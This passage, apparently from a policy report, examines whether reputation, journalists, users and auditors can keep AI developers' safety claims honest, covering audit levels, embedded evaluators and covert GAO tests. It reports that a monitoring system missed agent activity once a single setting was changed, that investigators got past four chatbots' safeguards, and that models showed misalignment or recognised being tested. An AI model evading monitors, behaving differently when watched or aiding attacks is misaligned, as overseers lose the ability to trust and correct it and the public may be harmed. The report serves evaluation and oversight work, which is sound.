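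Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, a travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Much of the agency's gain comes at those rivals' expense, so it doesn't add to the industry's total profit.

Yet stronger competition can also reduce total investment in safety, because firms with smaller profits gain less from avoiding accidents. With one plausible set of values in Tsoy's equations, going from two firms to ten cuts each firm's target level of safety by about a third if the provider does nothing extra. But with many firms, the provider has more customers to pay for its safety work, so it may invest enough to reverse the decline.

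The provider may still invest too little. Suppose a $4 million improvement would be worth $1 million to each of ten firms, or $10 million in total. If the provider can collect only 30% of that in fees, it gets back $3 million and doesn't make the improvement. Tsoy suggests that the government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. A minimum safety standard would also raise investment in the model, but too strict a standard could drive the provider out of the market.

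Tsoy derived these results mathematically and did not test them on data from real companies. The model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so a finding that firms invest "too much" doesn't mean their products are too safe.

A more important assumption for the honesty of safety claims is that the firms know how much the provider has invested before they negotiate the fee, so the provider has no chance to lie. If it could exaggerate its safety work and still collect the higher fee, it would have less reason to do the work.

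### Could journalists replace regulators?

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models where users might get reliable information. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy the strategies of those doing better. The four groups in the model are users, developers, regulators, and commentators such as journalists. Commentators can pay to investigate a developer, which always reveals whether its AI is safe, or they can guess.

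With the paper's values, in arbitrary units, a developer gains 4 if users adopt its product, loses 0.5 if it makes the product safe, and loses 1.5 if it is fined. The table shows the developer's average payoff if users follow the commentators' advice and guesses are wrong half the time.

| | Safe product | Unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators investigate | 3.5 | 0 |
| Commentators guess, and regulators enforce the rules | 1.5 | 1.25 |
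| Commentators guess, and regulators do nothing | 1.5 | 2 |

Reliable reporting makes safety far more profitable, even without a regulator. Once developers behave safely, regulators in the model have nothing to catch, so they stop spending money on enforcement. That would leave nobody to punish unsafe developers if the reporting later got worse.

Commentators investigate only if their reputation depends on it. If all users follow their advice, investigating pays when

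cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

If a commentator's guesses are wrong half the time, and the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong are both 1, the commentator will pay up to 1 to investigate. If an investigation costs 5, the reward and penalty must add up to more than 10 to make it worthwhile. When Balabanova and colleagues made investigation expensive and gave commentators little to gain or lose, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

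Investigating an AI developer's internal tests is probably expensive, and a journalist who pays for an investigation may still not learn the truth. The model's assumption that a paid investigation always succeeds is therefore optimistic.

In a second version of the model, commentators investigate regulators instead of developers. Users trust AI only if regulators are doing their job, which gives regulators a reason to enforce the rules. Everyone can end up cooperating for a wide range of parameter values, but not if regulation is very expensive and even unsafe AI is slightly useful.

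### Who keeps checking?

Users can also check AI products themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly, and it treats trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others check every time and stop using it if they find it unsafe, and still others check less often after several good experiences.

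A small share of careful users can make safety more profitable for a developer. Suppose the developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1. A safe product earns 3.5 per user per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from users who never check, but those who always check leave after the first of ten rounds, so it averages only 0.39 per round from them. Safety is therefore more profitable if more than about 11% of users check.

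However, the careful users pay for checks that protect everyone. Once developers behave well, each user can save money by not checking, and if enough users stop, unsafe products become profitable again. In simulations with these values, developers kept their products safe when checking was cheap. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, users eventually gave up on AI and developers stopped making it safe.

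Bashir and colleagues identify three simple long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, adopt it anyway, or adopt safe AI. The last outcome is stable without constant checking only if the penalty for unsafe AI is larger than the cost of safety. If the penalty is too small and unsafe AI is still of some use to users, they adopt it in the long run. This is worrying for catastrophic risks, because a model that could help a terrorist may be extremely useful to everybody else.

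The researchers also simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error. Safe development persisted at higher checking costs, especially when they often tried strategies at random. When 10% of choices were random, 56% of developers still made safe products at a checking cost of 2, half of what a user gained from a safe product. The mix of strategies helped because some users kept checking.

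In all these models, the researchers chose the values for the penalties and the costs of checking. The models help explain why cheap checks and meaningful penalties support each other, but they can't show how real customers would react to a developer's safety report.

### Tests with language models

Two of the studies used language models as the players. Balabanova and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large the payoffs for every combination of choices, and each player chose once. The models playing commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and those playing developers mostly chose safety when commentators were investigating them. Those playing regulators mostly declined to enforce the rules, even in some cases where the theory predicted enforcement.

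Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had the same two models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play games as a user, a developer and a regulator. In some games, the user could base its trust on the regulator's reputation. In single-round games, this option made GPT-4o's players more trusting and cooperative, but it usually led Mistral Large's users to reject AI and its developers and regulators to behave badly. Over ten rounds, cooperation by GPT-4o's developers and regulators declined, while cooperation by Mistral Large's dipped and then recovered.

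The same game therefore produced opposite results depending on which language model played it. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the choice of model strongly affects the results, and suggest that training data may have influenced how the models played. The experiments are more informative about these two models than about the companies and officials they were imitating.

### When good information is not enough

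Suppose a developer can make a $100 million profit from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm to people who never use it. The expected harm is $200 million, twice the profit. The developer, its customers and its investors could all know this from an honest report and still go ahead, because other people would bear the loss. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected profit in their formula leaves out such harm unless someone deliberately includes it.

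As in Poggi and Strulovici's model, liability is too weak if the developer can't pay for all the harm. A developer with only $5 billion expects to pay at most $50 million, so releasing the model is still profitable. BP was large enough to pay $65 billion for its oil spill, but a smaller company would have gone bankrupt and left others to pay much of the bill. The government could require developers to insure against the full loss, but an insurer might not be able to pay $20 billion either.

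Reputation also works badly for very rare disasters. A developer whose practices create a 0.1% chance of disaster each year has a 98% chance of going 20 years without one, which would leave it with the same record as a developer with no risk. Insurers have a similar difficulty because they have few or no past disasters from which to calculate a premium.

Such a developer also risks little by lying. Suppose only a disaster could expose its false claim, and the developer would otherwise earn $10 million a year, as in the first example. The risk of exposure lowers the value of its future profits by only about $0.9 million, from $90 million to $89.1 million, so it would lie for any gain larger than that.

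Markets have even less influence over models that a developer uses only internally. Nobody buys these models, so customers can't leave and procurement officers can't withhold contracts. Investors and insurers could still ask about them, but investors may welcome an internal model that speeds up research.

Finally, a developer may cut safety testing short because it fears a rival will launch first. Tsoy's main model has only one AI provider, so it leaves out this race. In the hypothetical example below, two developers each decide whether to finish six more weeks of safety tests. The figures are expected profits in millions of dollars, after subtracting what a developer loses because some customers know it skipped the tests.

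| | B finishes the tests | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes the tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 80 |
| **A launches now** | A 80, B 10 | A 40, B 40 |

Suppose two developers can each launch now or finish safety tests first, and each earns more by launching now, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip the tests and earn $40 million each, although they would have earned $50 million each if both had waited. Neither has to deceive anyone for this to happen, so more honest reports wouldn't change the outcome, but a rule requiring both to finish the tests would.

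## Can auditors be trusted to check what reputation cannot?

Auditors can check many safety claims that customers and investors have no way to test. How far auditors can be trusted depends on who chooses them, who pays them and who decides what they publish, and AI developers often have a large say in all three. Even a simple rule that two rival developers must finish their safety tests before launch requires someone to confirm that they did. Each developer gains by launching early, so its own word is weak evidence.

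### What direct verification adds

Direct verification means an outsider tests the model or inspects the evidence instead of relying on the developer's account. Larkfield, the invented developer whose model scored 70% on dangerous chemistry questions, could publish its two reassuring scores and omit the 70% without lying. An auditor with access to the test logs would find all three. If Larkfield had stopped testing after the 45% score, the logs would not contain the 70%, but an auditor could run its own tests on the version of the model that never refuses. And if the auditor could publish without Larkfield's consent, Larkfield could not keep the result from its customers. Audits therefore also strengthen the incentive that reputation provides, because a developer that lies is more likely to lose future business.

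Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might find that a developer's main product is safe but never see an internal version with wider permissions. The developer might also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, or guard its public service well and leave the model's weights poorly protected.

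The more confidence an audit is supposed to provide, the more access auditors need. At a minimum, they need to send the model large numbers of questions. To estimate the worst it could do, they need a version without safeguards, and sometimes its weights or permission to train it further. They also need incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Developers should not be able to watch the tests, because they could then prepare their next model for the same questions.

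An auditor also has to find out what the developer has left out. One method is to track how the developer used its computing power. Suppose Larkfield's chips ran for 100 million hours last year, and the training runs and other work it has listed account for 85 million. The remaining 15 million hours might reflect waste or poor record-keeping, or they might have gone into a model that Larkfield didn't mention. This accounting is technically difficult, so Brundage and colleagues expect less thorough audits to take developers' figures on trust.

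If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they say, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This could restore the unraveling that fails to occur in Dye's model, because an auditor who has been refused a particular log knows that the log exists, while a regulator may not know whether a developer has a bad result to hide.

### Four levels of assurance

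"Independent experts audited our model" could describe three weeks of outside testing or several years of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an audit could have found.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
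| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and power to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that interferes with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
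| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every leading developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if investment came quickly.

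The two cheaper kinds of audit depend on the developer not actively deceiving the auditor. They can catch Larkfield if it tested badly or reported only its best numbers, but probably not if it forged its logs. This is a serious gap because regulators most need to catch developers that set out to deceive.

The fee is unlikely to put off the largest developers, which could lose far more from a delayed launch or an embarrassing finding.

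An audit can also go out of date within days because developers change their models and safeguards so often. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate specify the model version and safety settings it covers, and lapse when the developer makes a material change.

### Terms for evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, points to precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners have a permanent presence at the largest American banks. Those inspectors work for public bodies with legal powers, but AI evaluators mostly rely on a contract with the company they examine.

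Evaluators who spend months working with a developer's staff may come to sympathise with them or hope to join the company. The paper suggests that evaluators could rotate between companies, wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed, and disclose financial and personal ties. It also suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere could review their findings. The paper doesn't propose excluding everyone who has ever had a connection with a developer, because strict rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. At a minimum, according to the paper, evaluators should control their own reports and have no significant commercial ties to the developer or payments that depend on the result.

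Evaluators and developers also have to agree on what the public will learn. They could publish nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report with evidence. The paper recommends a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not a finding it merely disliked, and the evaluator would tell readers if the removals affected its conclusions.

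A developer might be more willing to take part if it had the right to block publication. Suppose ten developers agree to assessments on those terms, evaluators find serious problems at four, and those four block publication. The public then sees six favourable reports, but readers who know that ten assessments took place can draw their own conclusions about the missing four. The paper's version of this right would still require the parties to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment, so readers could tell that a report was missing.

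If evaluators find something urgent, publication may be too slow. They could instead report it to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and finally to a government body. METR's public report on its first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, describes no formal procedure for this. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but if it had refused, METR would have had no agreed way to escalate them.

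### What evaluators have examined so far

Most of the embedded assessments so far have dealt with a few parts of two companies.

| 2026 | Developer | Evaluators | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR researcher for three weeks | Monitoring of internal AI agents |
| July–August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, on site for six days | How agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in |
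| Published 22 October | OpenAI | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research for three weeks | Monitoring of internal AI agents |
| Agreed 16 November | OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Models during training and internal use |
| Autumn | Anthropic | Six METR researchers | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices |

The March assessment shows why it can help auditors to work inside a company. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR's researcher found that changing one setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different source, so the monitoring system missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. A test of the public model would not have found it. METR (2026) reports that the later work at OpenAI also exposed several new weaknesses in monitoring.

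The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had tighter limits. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

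OpenAI's November agreements give outsiders more time. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company. They will check whether training rewarded models for working against the company, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's two reports, but not merely unfavourable findings.

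A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

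Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make interviews less useful.

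Anthropic has offered METR somewhat better terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block their publications, but it can ask them to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of its model designs. METR can then tell readers whether it thinks the removals were justified. Most other evaluators will get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

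METR has already shown that it will publish criticism. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR reviewed the argument using non-public material and concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, partly because a survey of the model's users was small and its questions were too crude. METR did not show that the risk was high, but a reader of Anthropic's report alone might not have realised how weak some of the evidence was.

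### What happens when companies pay their auditors?

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may be afraid to upset that developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, financial regulators and professional bodies often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. This limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are only a few leading developers. An auditor would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each one below 15%, so AI auditors would probably need other kinds of customer as well.

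Refusing fees solves only part of the problem, because a nonprofit evaluator still needs access to the next model and may worry about losing that access if its report is harsh.

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013. Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose the auditors and paid them. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

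The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system. It changed several things together:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a step known as a back-check
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

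Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms.

The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the cleanest 42%.

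Because the researchers assigned factories at random, this is much stronger evidence than the studies of self-reporting in other industries. It doesn't show which change mattered most, since all the factories in the new system got every change. It is also a limited guide to AI, where some of an auditor's judgments can't be checked by repeating a measurement. A technician can measure a chimney again, and a second auditor could repeat Larkfield's chemistry test, but the second auditor might reasonably disagree with the first about whether Larkfield's monitoring was good enough. Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder when only a few organisations have the expertise.

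Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the credit rating agencies that judge how likely they are to repay, which can lead to more favourable ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In 2012, the finance researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that while only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same corporate bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

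The rating agencies' failure before the 2008 financial crisis was much larger. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 later lost that rating. Issuers paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency. But the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices, so a different way of paying them might not have prevented the failure. Even a completely independent auditor could misjudge an AI danger that nobody has seen before.

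### Paying for vigilance

A government that pays auditors itself still has to decide what to reward. In *Both Eyes Open* (2024), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han study a government that wants thorough audits but cannot tell them from superficial ones. Like Balabanova and colleagues in their model of journalists, they use evolutionary game theory. Their main warning is that paying auditors mostly for catching unsafe behaviour can destroy the market for good audits.

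Suppose a thorough audit costs 3 more than a superficial one and always finds any danger that exists, while a superficial audit finds nothing. Developers learn how thorough their auditor is, and they cut corners only if the audit is superficial. The table shows each auditor's profit under three payment schemes, using illustrative figures.

| Payment | Thorough auditor | Superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|
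| 10 for each danger found | −3 | 0 |
| 5 for every audit | 2 | 5 |
| 5 for every audit, unless the government later finds that the auditor missed a danger (which it does 70% of the time) | 2 | 1.5 |

Paying auditors for each danger they find doesn't work, because a thorough auditor's clients behave well and leave the auditor nothing to find. If the auditor gives up, its clients start to cut corners again. A flat fee doesn't work either, because an auditor can do less work for the same money. Bova and his co-authors recommend what they call a vigilant incentive, which pays auditors unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

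In the example, if the fee is *F*, a thorough audit costs an extra *c*, and the government discovers a missed danger with probability *d*, thorough auditing is more profitable when

*F* × *d* > *c*

With an extra cost of 3 and a 70% chance of discovery, the fee has to exceed about 4.3. It has to exceed 10 at a 30% chance and 300 at a 1% chance. Back-checks like those in Gujarat could raise the chance of discovery for ordinary test results. They would help much less with dangers that appear only in a disaster, because the government may not learn for years that an auditor missed one.

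The money could come from outside a government's general budget. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, large customers and a levy on the industry as possible sources, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. Anthropic's reported annual rate of revenue in July was $65 billion. A 0.1% levy on that amount would raise $65 million a year from one company, somewhat less than the British AI Security Institute's £66 million a year.

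According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Accenture's role is hard to reconcile with the independence condition described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, which says evaluators should not, for example, own shares in the developer or receive funding from it.

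### Laws that create a role for auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. The audit is no longer voluntary, but the developer still hires the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The auditor also checks compliance with the law rather than whether a model is safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework might pass easily.

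California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers or models. A certified developer would get a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This could be a strong incentive to seek certification, since lawsuits may cost a developer much more than California's fines. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, each would have a reason to be lenient, as rating agencies do, unless the state was willing to remove those with low standards. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off.

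The 2025 version of another California proposal, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors and let the public report misconduct. The register would help officials see who is doing audits and whether complaints are accumulating, but it would be less useful for judging the quality of an audit.

Brundage and colleagues want an independent body that inspects auditors, repeats some of their work and can withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of public companies in the United States since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Enron collapsed despite having an outside auditor throughout, so a law that requires an audit without anyone to check the auditor could repeat the problem.

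### Tests that need no invitation

Investigators can test a public product without asking its developer. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its report is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November, according to MeriTalk (2026). The GAO chose these four because they are widely used. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about killing many people with an explosive device, and the other two to a scenario about attacking the electricity grid.

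All four systems blocked the investigators to some extent, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each system in less than 12 hours of testing. They then combined the systems' answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble attack plans. After conducting research and surveillance and consulting experts, the GAO judged the plans largely viable, although it did not carry them out and said that success would depend on other circumstances.

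This is strong evidence that a determined user could get round the safeguards of all four products at that time. The investigators used the systems as an ordinary customer might, so they didn't need special access or the developers' goodwill, and no developer could have prevented the finding by staying silent.

The tests are much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, that the results described one point in time, and that they did not support comparisons among the products. OpenAI asked which details in the plans had come from ChatGPT and which from elsewhere. This matters because a plan is weaker evidence of danger if most of it came from a library or from the investigators' own expertise. The GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

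The public report withholds the prompts and the methods that got past the safeguards, and its detailed findings don't name individual products. It is reasonable not to publish instructions for attackers, but without them outsiders can't repeat the tests or judge how much skill they required. Readers have to trust the GAO, as they would an auditor who had seen confidential evidence. Covert tests also can't reach models that a developer keeps for its own staff.

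### What audits cost and what they miss

The shortage of experts may be a tighter limit than money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading AI models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. If five developers each hosted a permanent team of six, the teams would need 30 people, more than Apollo's entire staff. Demand for audits could attract more people to the field, but a law requiring thorough audits too soon might instead produce many poor ones.

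Audits also create new ways for secrets to leak. An evaluator who works remotely may need passwords that thieves could steal, while one who works on site may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Company laptops, supervised rooms and limits on the notes evaluators can take off site can reduce these risks. But a developer that controls the evaluator's notes may also be able to control the findings.

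Written findings can end up in court. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives the example of the bank Capital One, which a court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. This risk gives developers a reason not to invite an auditor in, especially if they expect bad news. If audits remain voluntary, the developers with the most to hide may decline them.

A favourable audit can also lead people to take less care. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and an audit would catch six of them. The other four pass along with the 90 safe models, so a model that passes has about a 4% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. But if the regulator's own checks would have caught seven of the ten, and it drops them to rely on the audit instead, the number of dangerous models that get through rises from three to four. If the regulator kept its checks and they were independent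 of the audit, only about one would get through.

Finally, a good auditor may use a test that misses the danger. Anthropic's automated tests failed to detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. During one stage of training, OpenAI's o3 went from saying so in 2% of cases to over 20%. Auditors may be able to notice such changes if they have access to earlier versions of a model and its training records, but they can't be sure that a model that behaves well in a test would do the same outside it.

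### Which claims need an auditor?

Whether reputation can replace an auditor depends on what the developer is claiming.

| Claim | Can reputation keep it honest? | What an auditor adds |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely invents refund policies | Mostly, because customers notice the errors | A fair comparison with other products |
| The model scored 45% on dangerous chemistry before safeguards | Hardly, because customers never see that version | A search for missing results and a better attempt to draw out the ability |
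| The model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster | No, because even a dangerous developer will usually have a clean record | Checks on the safeguards and the reasoning, but no proof of the number |

A developer with repeat customers already has a reason to be truthful about faults that users can see, and published complaints or outside tests may be enough without an audit. Audits are most valuable to buyers who can't easily compare products. Harmful answers that only a skilled attacker can obtain are a harder case because most customers won't test for them, even though any outsider may be able to, so somebody has to pay for tests like the GAO's.

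Auditors need to verify claims about internal models, unpublished results and monitoring systems directly, because customers will rarely expose a lie about them. The auditor therefore needs access that the developer can't withdraw after an unwelcome finding, and an income that doesn't depend on the developer's approval. METR's arrangement with Anthropic partly meets these conditions, but it depends on a voluntary commitment.

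Ordinary testing cannot rule out rare disasters. If a model fails each test with probability *f*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. For one in a million, it needs about three million, and every test has to resemble the situations in which the model might cause a disaster. Nobody knows how to write such tests for events that have never happened. An auditor can still test the safeguards meant to prevent a disaster by attacking them, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic in March.
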